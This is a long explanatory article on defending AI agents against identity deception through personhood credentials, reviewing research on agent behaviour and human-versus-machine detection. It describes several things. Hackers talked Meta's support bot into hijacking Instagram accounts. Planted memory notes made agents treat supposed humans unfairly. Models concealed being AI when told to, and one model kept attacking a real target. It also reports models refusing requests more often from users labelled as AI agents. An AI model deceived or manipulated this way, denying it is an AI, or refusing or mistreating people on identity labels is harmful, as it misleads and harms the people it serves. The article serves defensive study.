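# Cryptographic proof of humanity as a defence for AI agents against identity deception

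## What is identity deception, and what would a proof of humanity have to show?

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that takes actions through software tools as well as producing text. For example, it can reset a password, send money or change a file. Before it acts on a request, it needs some idea of who is asking. Identity deception means misleading an agent about whether it is dealing with a human, or about which human it is dealing with. Cryptographic proof of humanity is a proposed defence. An organisation checks that someone is a real human being and gives them a digital credential, which software can later verify mathematically instead of judging by a face, a voice or a writing style.

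At the end of May 2026, hackers took over several Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to attach new email addresses to them. The assistant did so without a verification check, according to MacRumors' *Meta AI Support Bot Helped Hackers Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026), and the hackers then used the new addresses to change the passwords. They needed no malware and no access to the victims' email, as The Next Web reported in *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta's own AI chatbot*. Pro-Iranian images briefly appeared on the accounts of the Obama White House and of the Chief Master Sergeant of the U.S. Space Force, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Instagram says it has fixed the fault.

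The assistant treated whoever was typing as the owner of the account. Asking for proof of humanity would not have stopped the hackers, because they were human and could have provided it honestly. The assistant needed evidence that the person typing owned the account and was allowed to change it, which proof of humanity alone does not provide.

One form of deception about humanity is a machine passing as a person. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes AI-made faces, simulated people on video calls and software that browses the web much as an ordinary user does. It also describes a subtler form, in which an AI agent admits to being one but claims to act for a user who does not exist. Victims can lose large sums even when they can see and hear the impostor. In *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*, DiResta recounts how an employee of the engineering company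 Arup wired roughly 25.5 million dollars after a video conference with deepfakes of his finance chief and several colleagues. An AI agent that receives its requests as text has less evidence to judge by than he had.

Someone can also persuade an agent that a real person is a bot, a simulated character or part of a test. The literature on credentials has much less to say about this. Adler and colleagues touch on it in footnotes: people online sometimes falsely accuse an account of being a bot, and once credentials become common, others may write off authentic speech as disinformation because its author has none. For an agent the danger is more direct. Developers test agents with invented customers and staged emergencies, so "this customer is fictional" is not an absurd conclusion for an agent to reach, and an agent that reaches it might see no harm in exposing the customer's data or ignoring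 a plea for help. (Whether agents really do behave differently under that doubt is a question for experiments.)

A valid credential is evidence that its holder is not a machine posing as a human, and it lets a real person rebut the claim that they are simulated. But the lack of one shows very little as long as most people have never had one. An agent that treats it as a sign of a machine will mistake real people for machines, which is what the second kind of deceiver wants.

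### Keys, signatures and credentials

All of these schemes rely on digital signatures. *Security Without Identification* (Chaum, 1985) explains them using a codebook in two halves, like a bilingual dictionary in which both languages are English. The front half turns each word into an unrelated word, and the back half turns it back. The owner keeps the front half secret and hands out the back half. Anyone who can decode a message into sensible English with the back half knows that the holder of the front half encoded it. The front half is the private key, the back half is the public key, and the encoded message is the signature.

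Real systems do this with numbers. In the version Chaum described, the signer writes the message as a hundred-digit number and repeats the digits to get a two-hundred-digit number $m$. The signer then raises $m$ to a secret power $P$, in a special arithmetic where a matching public power $x$ undoes the scrambling:

$s = m^P$, and $s^x = m$.

The recipient computes $s^x$ and checks that the two halves of the result match. A forger who lacks $P$ would have to find some other way to a number that unscrambles so neatly, which experts at the time thought would take the fastest computers millions of years. Chaum was careful to add that nobody had proved this. (Computers can now break keys of the length he described, and current systems use longer ones.)

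A signature can also show that a counterpart currently holds the private key. The verifier sends a fresh challenge, such as a random number, and asks for a signature on it, so a copied old signature will not work. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes using this check to identify an AI agent. The mathematics is the same whether a person or a program holds the key.

So somebody else has to vouch that the holder is human. An issuer examines a person and signs a statement about them. The holder keeps the statement, and a verifier checks the issuer's signature on it. A driving licence works the same way: a licensing office issues it, and the driver shows it at a car-hire desk. *AI Identity* (2026) describes the usual digital form, the verifiable credential standardised by the World Wide Web Consortium, which the holder keeps in a digital wallet and can show without going through a central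 identity provider. The format alone doesn't show that the holder is human, since the company Indicio issues such credentials to AI agents.

A personhood credential certifies only that its holder is a real person, without saying which one. With a zero-knowledge proof, the holder can prove they have the credential without revealing the credential itself. Adler and colleagues define it as certifying that the issuer "believes its holder to be a real person" who has not already received one from that issuer. Cryptography protects this statement against tampering, but whether the issuer's belief is correct depends on what the issuer checked at enrolment.

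Attestations and provenance records are two other kinds of signed statement that appear alongside credentials. An attestation comes from trusted hardware or software and describes a device, a key or a user's action, for example by confirming that a key is stored in a genuine phone. A provenance record shows where a piece of content came from and how people or programs edited it. DiResta, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, cautions that hardware attestation does not prove humanness by itself, and that provenance labels authenticate content but not the actor behind it. Adler and colleagues give the example of a fraudulent campaign in which many AI-run accounts only repost things real people wrote, so the content is human but the accounts are not.

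### Six claims inside "this is a human"

Suppose a bank's agent gets a message from a customer's account asking it to move the customer's savings to a new payee. The message comes with proof that the sender is human. That proof could support any of six claims.

| Short name | The claim | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A living person controls this key | The same person may control a thousand other keys |
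| Uniqueness | That person counts only once here | A program may be running the account by now |
| Presence | The person is there at this moment | He or she may be passing on a machine's words |
| Authorship | The person wrote this message | The writer may have nothing to do with the account |
| Identity | It is this particular person | He or she may have no right to make the request |
| Authority | This person is entitled to ask for this | The request may still be unwise, or made under threat |

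Identity and authority can be genuine when presence and authorship are not. DiResta describes a group chat in which an agent began answering from its owner's WhatsApp account. The account was his, as everyone believed, and he had given the agent access, but he was not present and had not written the messages. The other members noticed because the style was wrong, and the agent admitted to being a bot when they asked. The case of the Instagram hackers is roughly the reverse, since they were living people at the keyboard but were not who they claimed to be and had no authority to act.

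Personhood credentials aim at the first two rows. Adler and colleagues concede that someone could hand a verified dating profile to an AI and have it run a romance scam, and that the credential would only stop that person from running a hundred such profiles at once. To protect privacy, the credential does not establish legal identity by default, so a company that makes video avatars could not use it to check that customers are animating their own faces. For the same reason, the bank's agent would need another check as well as the credential before it moved the money.

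One claim in the table can also hold when others fail. If a customer authorises an AI agent to pay bills, authority holds while presence and authorship fail. DiResta argues that users should be able to prove the most limited claim a situation calls for, without giving up their full civil identity. Whoever designs the agent on the other side therefore first has to work out which claim the decision depends on. A poll depends on uniqueness, while a transfer depends on identity and authority, the only rows on which a human customer and a human thief differ.

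Uniqueness differs from the other properties because nothing a single counterpart does can demonstrate it. In 2002, Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* gave that name to the forging of multiple identities by one actor. The paper concerns computer networks that store copies of a file with several strangers for safety, which gives no protection if the strangers are all the same machine. A network might set every newcomer a hard puzzle, assuming that one machine cannot do the work of two. Douceur showed that an attacker with a hundred times the resources of the weakest honest member can still appear as a hundred members. If newcomers take the test at different times, the attacker can repeat it to create any number of identities.

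Vouching is no better, because once an attacker controls as many accepted members as the network requires for a recommendation, those members can recommend any number of fake identities. Douceur concluded that without a logically central authority to tie each identity to one entity, the attack is always possible except under conditions that no large system meets. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that he offered no method for the authority to ensure that each identity belongs to one entity. Issuers of personhood credentials now have that task.

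An agent can meet the problem in ordinary work. Adler and colleagues mention buyers on auction sites who invent several other bidders, all making low offers, to make the seller think the item is worth less. An agent selling something for its principal (the person whose instructions it follows) could be misled in the same way, and checking that a human controlled each bidder would not help if the same human controlled them all.

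### Where the idea came from

Most of the design is older than the worry about AI. In 1985, Chaum feared a "dossier society", in which organisations would use shared identity numbers to pool their records on everybody. He wanted each person to use a different pseudonym with each organisation, and to transfer credentials between pseudonyms without anyone being able to link them. Researchers now call such tools anonymous credentials. To stop people from cheating by collecting several complete sets of pseudonyms, Chaum proposed an "is-a-person" organisation, which would take a thumbprint, check that it was not already on file, and give each person one signature. He thought the collection of thumbprints posed little danger because the organisation could not link them with anything.

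Programs became the problem once the web let them vote and open accounts. In November 1999, Slashdot asked its readers to name the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program to stuff the ballot, and students at MIT responded with their own. MIT won by 21,156 votes to 21,032, and no other school reached 1,000. *CAPTCHA*, by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, uses this story to introduce an automated test, such as reading a distorted word, that most humans pass and current programs fail. *Mandatory human participation*, by Xu, Lipton and colleagues (2003), describes the change as asking "are you human?" instead of "who are you?"

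Von Ahn and colleagues acknowledged from the start that nobody can prove a program will never pass a test that humans pass. They reasoned that the human brain is itself a program that passes it. A CAPTCHA also cannot show that each account belongs to a different person, because one person can solve fifty CAPTCHAs and open fifty accounts.

Blockchain designers cared about counting participants. Cryptocurrencies resist Sybil attacks by giving influence in proportion to computing power or wealth, and in 2017 Borge, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, in *Proof-of-Personhood*, proposed giving each person an equal share instead. They described a party where the doors close at a set time, the organisers record one key from each guest, and an ink stamp stops anyone from queuing twice. Guests may cover their faces, since the scheme relies only on each of them having one body. *Identity and Personhood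 in Digital Democracy* (2020) defends the principle by arguing that people can lose, sell or steal attributes of identity, whereas personhood ends only with death or permanent incapacity. This is a fair point about personhood, but it doesn't apply to the token on a guest's phone, which a thief can take or the guest can sell.

Adler and colleagues, a large group from OpenAI, Microsoft, Harvard, MIT and elsewhere, turned this into an argument about AI. They wrote that machines were becoming harder to tell from people online and cheaper to run in large numbers. They based their credential on AI systems' inability to pass as a person offline or break strong cryptography. Co-author Tobin South told MIT News, in *3 Questions*, that AIs cannot turn up at the DMV, the American office that issues driving licences. The offline part of the argument has since become slightly weaker. DiResta reports that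 agents now recruit people through a service called RentAHuman to do physical tasks for them, and a hired person could go to such an office on an agent's behalf.

The verifiers in the 2024 paper are mostly websites and other online services deciding whom to let in. AI agents appear as impostors to keep out or as assistants that a credential holder might send, but hardly ever as verifiers that could be fooled.

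## Does an agent act differently when it doubts that its counterpart is human?

An agent's identity belief is its current belief about who or what its counterpart (the person or program it is dealing with) is. The belief may come from the agent's instructions, a note in its memory, or its own inferences. Proof of humanity is worth using only if such beliefs change what agents do. If an agent treated a customer, a chatbot and an invented test character exactly alike, persuading it that the customer was a chatbot or a test character would do no harm.

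Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, tested this by adapting experiments that the social psychologist Henri Tajfel described in 1970. People in those experiments favoured their own group when sharing out rewards, even though the groups were arbitrary. The researchers gave a similar task to 64 agents, all running on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Each agent played a pupil at the same boarding school.

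### Sharing points between two groups

In each trial, one agent divides points between two other pupils by choosing one of 13 columns in a table. The agent gets no points itself and knows only which group each recipient belongs to. In one version of the table, column 1 gives 18 points to the first recipient and 6 to the second, column 7 gives 12 to each, and columns after 7 favour the second recipient. When the recipients come from different groups, the member of the agent's own group always comes first, so choosing column 7 treats them equally and choosing a lower column favours the agent's own group.

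The experimenters used three versions of the table, which differ in how many points the outsider loses for each extra point the insider gets. The outsider loses one point under "equal penalty", about two under "double penalty", and about half a point under "half penalty". The agents also had to divide points between two members of the same group as a baseline, since an agent that simply tended to choose low-numbered columns would do so there too.

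Wang and colleagues first split the 64 agents into two groups of 32. With equal penalties, the agents chose column 4.17 on average when the recipients came from different groups, compared with 6.84 and 6.88 when both came from the same group. Column 4 gives the insider 15 points and the outsider 9. They then put all 64 agents in one group and told them that the other group was entirely human. The average rose to 6.72, and the favouritism was no longer detectable.

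Then they planted a belief in the agents that no live person was taking part and that the word "human" was only part of the scenario. They put it in the agent's profile, a standing description it consults for every decision, or in its memory, where it keeps notes on earlier trials. When they corrupted both, the equal-penalty average fell to 2.88. That is close to column 3, which gives the insider twice as many points as the outsider, and is more lopsided than the agents had been with one another.

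| Average column when the recipients came from different groups | Double penalty | Equal penalty | Half penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other group made up of agents | 4.67 | 4.17 | 2.84 |
| Other group described as human | 6.73 | 6.72 | 6.95 |
| Described as human, profile corrupted | 6.53 | 6.38 | 6.16 |
| Described as human, memory corrupted | 6.34 | 3.05 | 2.82 |
| Described as human, both corrupted | 6.02 | 2.88 | 2.22 |
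| Both corrupted, with a defence | 6.89 | 6.96 | 6.70 |

Most of the damage came from corrupting the agents' memory. Corrupting the profile alone moved the averages by less than one column, and that effect faded over the trials, while the effect of corrupted memory persisted. Wang and colleagues mark all the profile results as highly significant, but the gaps are only about twice the reported standard errors, so these results deserve less weight than the others. The double-penalty figures are fairly reassuring, because even with both profile and memory corrupted, the agents only slightly favoured their own group when doing so heavily penalised the outsider.

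The experiment rules out some simpler explanations. When both recipients came from the same group, the agents stayed close to column 7 in every setting, so the tampering had not simply made their choices erratic. Swapping the two rows of the table reversed the direction of the choices, as expected if the agents were responding to the groups and not to the position of the columns. In the half-penalty table, lopsided choices produce more points in total, but the agents did not make such choices within a group, as they would have if they were maximising the total.

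Wang and colleagues explain the pattern by proposing that language models learn group favouritism from human writing, but also learn a norm of treating humans fairly. The norm restrains the favouritism only while the agent believes that a human is there. The agent's choices fit this explanation, but the experiment did not examine the model's internal workings to confirm it.

### The "humans" were a label

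No people took part in any of the trials, so the experimenters were planting a true belief when they suggested that no live human was present. The agents that rejected the label were better informed than those that accepted it. An agent harms nobody by taking points away from a fictional pupil, and a person who knew that the other players were fictional might well take them too. So it would be wrong to read the result as hostility towards people.

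The study shows that the agents' fairness depended on a belief that someone else could change. This is worrying because a false belief could have the same effect. For example, a note in memory that wrongly describes a bank's customer as a test character might make the agent less careful with the customer's real savings. Wang and colleagues did not test anything like this, and they say that their evidence comes from laboratory-style settings and that the harm in real deployments remains to be established.

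The 64 agents were also copies of one model with different invented personalities, so they are much less informative than 64 different models would be. The attacker in the experiment could write directly to an agent's profile or memory. Wang and colleagues have in mind a malicious platform operator, compromised software or an outsider trusted to set up the agent. An ordinary customer has no such access, and the experiment does not show whether a counterpart could produce the same belief just by talking.

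### A defence that starts from the right answer

Wang and colleagues propose that agent software should treat identity as a "verified anchor". The software would keep a few protected facts about the counterpart separate from the agent's editable text, check them at the start of each session, and restore any that had changed. They also propose screening what goes into memory, so that an unsupported claim about who is human is not stored as a lasting fact.

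The tested prototype was simpler than this. It scans any text entering the profile or memory for claims about identity that no trusted channel has confirmed. It replaces them with a note that the agent cannot verify who its counterpart is and will go by the labels that come with the task. Under the combined attack, this brought the equal-penalty average back from 2.88 to 6.96, and the favouritism disappeared with all three versions of the table.

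But the experimenters labelled the other group as human, and the defence worked by making the agents accept that label. A deployed agent has no experimenter to label its counterpart, so credentials would have to do it. The test therefore assumes what a proof of humanity is meant to provide. It shows that screening can stop false notes from displacing a trustworthy label, though engineering a tamper-resistant field for that label in a real system is a separate problem. If a fraudster had supplied the label, the same screening would have protected it too.

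A filter of this kind also disadvantages honest people, because it cannot distinguish a false claim from a true but unverified one. If a customer protests that she is a real person, the agent would have no more reason to store her unverified claim than an impostor's.

### Whom do models believe?

An agent's belief about whether its counterpart is human could also affect how much weight it gives to what the counterpart says. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) examined this with 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and ranged from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters.

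The design follows Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which people often went along with a group that gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. Soffer and colleagues used a text version of the line test and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly in science and logic. A model first answered each question alone. If it was right, the researchers asked the question again in a fresh conversation and included scripted answers from seven other participants, who all chose the same wrong option. They measured conformity as the share of initially correct answers that the model changed to the group's wrong one.

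With no labels on the participants, the models conformed 13.3% of the time. When the experimenters labelled the participants as AI assistants and told the model that it was one too, conformity rose to 17.4%. When they labelled the participants as human, it was 11.8%, not significantly different from the unlabelled rate. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training models to defer to people may keep them from discounting human opinions as they do those of other outsiders. A simpler explanation, they add, is that models may assume unlabelled participants in a study are human anyway.

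For identity deception, comparing the human and AI labels with each other matters more than comparing either with the neutral figure. The models agreed with the same wrong answers 5.6 percentage points more often when the answers appeared to come from machines rather than people, a highly significant difference. An impostor trying to mislead these models would have done better to pose as an AI than as a person, whereas the usual worry is about machines that pretend to be human.

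The models also responded to arbitrary group labels. When Soffer and colleagues assigned them to "Group Blue" and labelled the other participants Blue or Green, conformity was 16.4% with the model's own colour and 4.2% with the other, a much larger gap than the one between AI and human. Perhaps "human" and "AI" work partly as group labels too, in which case the effect is only weak evidence of what models have learnt about people.

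Most of these effects vanished when the experimenters asked the models to explain their reasoning before answering. Neutral conformity halved to 6.7%, compared with 8.1% for AI groups and 7.4% for human groups, and these rates did not differ significantly. Agents that reason at length before they act, as many now do, should therefore be less affected. Soffer and colleagues note that operators often limit reasoning to save money, which would bring the effects back.

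In a further test, the experimenters labelled some participants as "safety-audited" or "safety-aligned" and others as lacking that status. Models that weren't told their own status followed a wrong majority 19.6% of the time when the majority had the status and 6.2% when it lacked it. The label was a few words in the prompt, with no proof behind it. A model might respond to the words "verified human" in much the same way whether or not anyone had checked, so the checking has to happen outside the model.

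### Stated trust and actual choices

A model's stated trust in humans and algorithms is a poor guide to how it will act. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, IASEAI proceedings, 2026), eight models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic rated how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, such as flying a plane or recommending music. All eight rated the human experts higher on average, by between 5 and 31 points on a scale of 1 to 100.

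The researchers then showed each model ten predictions from a human expert and ten from an algorithm, along with the true outcomes, and had it bet 100 imaginary dollars on whichever it expected to get the next case right. One of the two had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The human was the better predictor in half of the trials, so a careful model should have bet on the algorithm half of the time. When the task was predicting students' performance, the models bet on the algorithm in 69.9% of trials. They showed no consistent preference when both predictors were called algorithms, which suggests that the labels caused the preference.

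Those results came from 2024 models. In January 2026 Bo and colleagues repeated the work with six newer models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4 families, and much of the pattern had disappeared. The average gap in stated trust was close to zero, and models that did prefer one side now more often preferred the algorithm. The bets were far more accurate, and the remaining tilt towards algorithms was of borderline statistical significance. Neither task involves a counterpart who asks for something, so the study is only indirect evidence about identity deception. But it shows that a bias of this sort can shrink or reverse within two years, so a result from GPT-4o mini may not describe the agents that companies use now.

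### Tests on newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of the belief-corruption experiment on the models of late 2026. In the nearest large test, *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models from American and Chinese developers, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, for help with gaining power or taking it from someone else. They wrote each request in two versions that were as alike as possible, one with a human user and one with a user that said it was an AI agent.

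The models refused the AI agent more often in every category. The odds of a refusal roughly doubled for requests that would shift power, and rose by a factor of 1.43 for control requests that would not. Doubling the odds would take a model from refusing one request in five to refusing one in three. In this setting, a machine can therefore gain by posing as a person, and a model that mistakes a person for a machine is more likely to refuse that person's requests.

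Some of the difference may be good judgement. An AI agent that asks for help displacing someone from a position of power is more alarming than an ambitious employee who asks for the same thing, so a sensible assistant might refuse only the agent. The higher refusal rate on the control requests is harder to explain this way. Martorell and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning, and the findings of Soffer and colleagues suggest that the gap might be smaller in agents that reason before they answer.

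An agent may also treat people badly even when it is sure they are human. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of the open model Qwen3-32B on invented documents about the people who use AI. One set portrayed users as mostly helpful and another as mostly exploitative. The copies then played a trust game, in which a player starts with ten dollars and sends some of it to a partner. The amount sent triples, and the partner decides how much to give back.

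The copy that had read about exploitative users sent an average of 8 cents to a person with a record of giving little back, but 7.19 dollars to a random device with the same record. Convincing this copy that its partner was human would have left the partner worse off. The copies still differed substantially when the person's record was marked as verified by the platform. Kumar and colleagues produced these attitudes deliberately, and their second model, OLMo, showed a weaker contrast, so the figures do not describe an ordinary assistant. They do show that an agent's attitudes can still affect how it treats a counterpart after verification has established what that counterpart is.

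### How strong is the case?

Good evidence shows that labels such as "human" and "AI" can change what language models do, since the effect appears across different tasks and in models from several developers. The direction of the effect is much less predictable. In one experiment a machine had more influence when it disclosed that it was a machine, while in another it received less help. Using reasoning or a newer model can remove most of the difference.

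There is less evidence about the more dangerous belief, that a counterpart is not real at all. PowerBench and the conformity experiment compare humans with AI systems that the model has no reason to think imaginary. Only Wang and colleagues introduced the idea that nobody was there, and they did so in one small model that was handing out imaginary points. A correct belief would not be enough by itself either. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model kept attacking a target in a simulated replay despite ample evidence that the target was a real person.

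This evidence is enough to justify protecting an agent's beliefs about its counterpart's identity where a mistake would have serious consequences, but it doesn't show how much harm the protection would prevent. Measuring that would require an experiment that gives current agents realistic tools, leaves their reasoning switched on, and varies only the evidence about the counterpart.

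## Can an agent tell a human from a machine by conversation alone?

Conversation is the easiest evidence for an agent to obtain about its counterpart. The best language models can use it to identify a machine more often than people can, but they still make too many mistakes for an agent to rely on them when a customer's savings are at stake. In many of these mistakes, they take a real person for a machine.

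### The Turing test behind the data

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is the person. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the game with modern language models and published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026. Dolan (2026) reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that the players were 126 students and 158 people recruited online, and that each judge had five minutes to chat with both the person and the machine. In some games the model played an introverted young person familiar with internet culture.

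With the persona, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of its games and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56%. Without it, the figures were 36% and 38%. A judge who was guessing would choose the machine half the time, so judges picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human more often than chance, and more often than they picked the real person. The judges did better against ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that uses simple rules to turn a user's words into replies, and mistook it for the human 23% of the time.

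Longer conversations made little difference. When Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 new players and fifteen-minute conversations, judges chose GPT-5 over the real person in 59% of its games. The students did slightly better than the online players, and UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* suggests this was because they could question one another about campus life. An agent usually has no such common ground with a stranger.

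### Language models as judges

*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether software can do the judge's job. It uses 557 pairs of transcripts from the five-minute games. In each pair, the same human judge questions a person in one transcript and a machine in the other, and the software has to say which is which.

GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, chose correctly in 89.4% of pairs, compared with 77.9% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 75.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The original human judges were right in 54.6% of the same games, although they could ask their own questions and the software could only read the conversations. Smaller models did much worse, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did no better than chance. Telling Opus to reason at length before answering improved its score by less than half a percentage point.

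These averages conceal a large difference between machines with a persona and machines without one.

| Judge | All pairs | Machine had no persona | Machine had a persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9% | 95.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 93.4% | 57.6% |
| Human judges | 54.6% | 68.5% | 39.9% |

Opus nearly always identified a machine that made no special effort to seem human, but did little better than chance with one that did. An impostor would presumably make that effort, so the last column is the relevant one for identity deception.

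GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed when the machine had a persona. Hager and colleagues attribute this to the different evidence each judge uses. A language model relies on meaning. It considers whether the witness is coherent, responds naturally and knows what a person would know, and a persona changes all of these. GPTZero instead measures statistical patterns in word choice. Language models build text from words that are likely to follow one another, so a passage that is predictable in this way probably came from one. Playing a bored teenager apparently leaves enough of that pattern for GPTZero to detect.

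The results were reversed with ELIZA. GPTZero was right in only 59.0% of those pairs, whereas Opus and GPT-5.5 were right every time. ELIZA's replies are obviously mechanical to a reader, but they come from templates a person wrote, so they lack the patterns GPTZero has learnt to find. Hager and colleagues conclude that GPTZero is "more of an LLM detector than an AI detector". They did not test whether combining the two kinds of judge works better, but an agent could consult both.

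The result also doesn't show that statistical detection works in general. DetectGPT, an open-source tool, makes small changes to a passage and measures how much less probable the new wording is. It scored 46.3%, slightly worse than guessing, although Hager and colleagues ran it with a very small language model.

### Judging one conversation instead of two

An agent rarely has a second transcript to compare. A detector given two transcripts only has to rank them, so it can be right even if both look suspicious, but classifying a single transcript requires a cutoff. When Hager and colleagues had GPTZero classify the witnesses one at a time, its accuracy fell to 77.4%.

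When most counterparts are human, a detector that is right 77.4% of the time about people and machines alike can flag more people than machines. Suppose 1,000 customers contact a bank's agent and 50 of them are machines. The detector would flag about 39 of the machines and about 215 of the people, so more than five out of six flagged customers would be human. It would miss the other 11 machines.

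Even 77.4% may be too high an estimate for a bank today. The machine witnesses were ELIZA and models from 2024 and early 2025. The best judges came out later and, as Hager and colleagues note, may have been trained on text from those models. The questioners were also trying to expose a machine, so the transcripts probably contain more clues than an ordinary chat about a lost card.

*Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* gives a reason to think that the age of the witnesses matters. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed a model a single text by another model, such as a maths solution, a summary or an answer to a moral question, and asked whether the writer belonged to the GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama or Mistral family. The judge was right 33.8% of the time when the writer had been released before the end of the judge's training data. Accuracy fell to 14.9% when the writer was newer, below the 20%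 expected from random guessing.

Models were best at recognising text from their own family, many with over 90% accuracy. But on the maths solutions, the GPT models scored only 0.37 out of 1 for recognising their own family on a measure that also penalises false alarms. These figures could result from models naming their own family too readily. No human wrote any of the samples, so the experiment tested whether a model can identify which machine wrote a text, not whether it can tell a machine from a human. Still, an agent that relies on familiarity will be weakest against the latest models, which an impostor is free to use.

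### Real people fail the test too

In a paired test, every wrong answer means rejecting a real person. Opus rejected the real person in 41% of the pairs where the machine had a persona. Those people had answered naturally for five minutes while trying to convince a judge that they were human.

People may doubt that their conversation partner is human even when they have no machine to compare them with. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants to divide a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision by text with ChatGPT-5.5 and others with another participant. The experimenters truthfully told everyone which kind of adviser they would have and that the study involved no deception. Afterwards, only 64% of those advised by a person believed that their adviser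 was human (95% confidence interval 56% to 72%), and 60% of the human advisers believed that the person they were advising was human.

Everyone who had talked to the chatbot correctly said so, but they had been told, and the chatbot did not try to pass as human. It wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 64.5 for a human adviser. Some of the doubt about whether the human advisers were human may also have come from distrust of psychologists, who do sometimes mislead their subjects, rather than from anything in the chat. But if more than a third of people remain unconvinced after an explicit assurance and several minutes of real conversation, a customer who tells a suspicious agent that she is human is in a weak position.

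### CAPTCHAs

An agent could also give its counterpart a CAPTCHA, but fewer puzzles remain that people can solve and programs cannot. On *Open CaptchaWorld*, a collection of web puzzles from 2025, people scored 93.3% and the best agent about 40%, according to MBZUAI's *CAPTCHAs aren’t just annoying, they’re a reality check for AI agents*. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 60% of Google's reCAPTCHA v2 challenges and GPT-5 passed 28%, largely because GPT-5 thought for so long that the challenges timed out.

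In *TuringSpace*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (November 2026) described the existing puzzle collections as largely solved. They built 125 new puzzles that require spatial understanding, such as clicking and dragging a sofa around the corner of a corridor. People solved 94.1% of them, GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 65.3%.

A gap of 20 points is too small to distinguish people from machines reliably. Requiring several correct answers doesn't solve the problem, because people make mistakes too. Ding and colleagues tested three versions of each puzzle, and people solved all three for 84.8% of the puzzles, compared with 58.4% for GPT-6 Astra. A site that required three passes in a row would turn away about one person in seven and still admit this model more than half the time. Such puzzles also become less effective once models are trained on them. After training on 55,000 worked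 solutions, a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, went from solving 1.6% of the puzzles to 33.1%.

Checking how a visitor solves the puzzle seems more promising. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types of CAPTCHA. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% of the standard puzzles and 62% of harder versions. For eight of the types, the study then accepted a correct answer only if the record of clicks and drags fitted the way the puzzle was meant to be solved. On those eight, Opus fell from 88% to 23.8%, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 45%. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) applies the same idea to 30 tasks, mostly from cognitive psychology, which 97 people and three AI agents carried out in a browser. Newer models have since overtaken those used in both studies. Also, a website can record mouse movements, but an agent reading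 an email or a chat message sees only the finished text.

Strong models still get stuck on CAPTCHAs. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, quotes an account of a Claude model powerful enough for Anthropic to restrict access to it. The model had to find the odd shape out in a set of images, and it went over the same images until the challenge expired. But an occasional failure does not stop an impostor who can try again. A human impostor can also solve the puzzle himself and then let a program take over the conversation.

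### Asking the machine to identify itself

It would be simpler if machines said what they were. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure By Design*, propose that developers build models to admit to being AI whenever a user asks directly. The model could still play a character, but it would have to step out of the role to answer that one question. They note that the EU AI Act and California's BOT Act already require services to tell users when they are dealing with an AI system, with little guidance on how to do so reliably in a live conversation. (The EU's transparency obligations for providers and deployers are in Article 50 of the Act.)

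The proposal suits agents in that they can ask every time. Gausen and colleagues concede that it cannot help people who never think to ask, such as a parent who hears a cloned voice pleading for ransom money.

Agents do not reliably answer truthfully when asked whether they are AI. Gausen and colleagues put 20 versions of the question to six models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3. When instructed to be a helpful assistant, most models disclosed that they were AI almost every time. When given a name and an age, most disclosed it less than 50% of the time, and when told to hide being AI, all six did so less than 1.5% of the time. Adding a contrary instruction to always disclose raised the rate, but it stayed below 25%.

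Better training could raise these figures, and newer models may already do better. Gausen and colleagues argue that disclosure built into a model would persist wherever a company deployed it, whereas a company can leave a label off its website. This would help against careless businesses and against fraudsters who use a commercial model that discloses. But the sender chooses the model, so someone set on deceiving an agent can retrain an open one not to disclose, or use a program that never did. The law has a similar gap, since it can punish a fraudster who ignores it but cannot ensure that his software discloses during the conversation.

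An agent should therefore trust the answer "I am an AI" more than "I am human". Few impostors gain by claiming to be an AI, so the claim is usually worth believing, although the conformity experiment of Soffer and colleagues showed that some might gain. An honest customer and a lying machine would both claim to be human, so the customer needs to show something that the machine cannot produce for itself, such as a personhood credential.

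## How does a personhood credential prove humanity without revealing identity?

A personhood credential separates the issuer's check of a person from that person's later proof that they passed it. Cryptography Engineering's *Anonymous credentials* (2026) compares this to a club where a doorman checks a guest's identity card and gives them a plain wristband. The barman serves anyone with a wristband and never sees a name.

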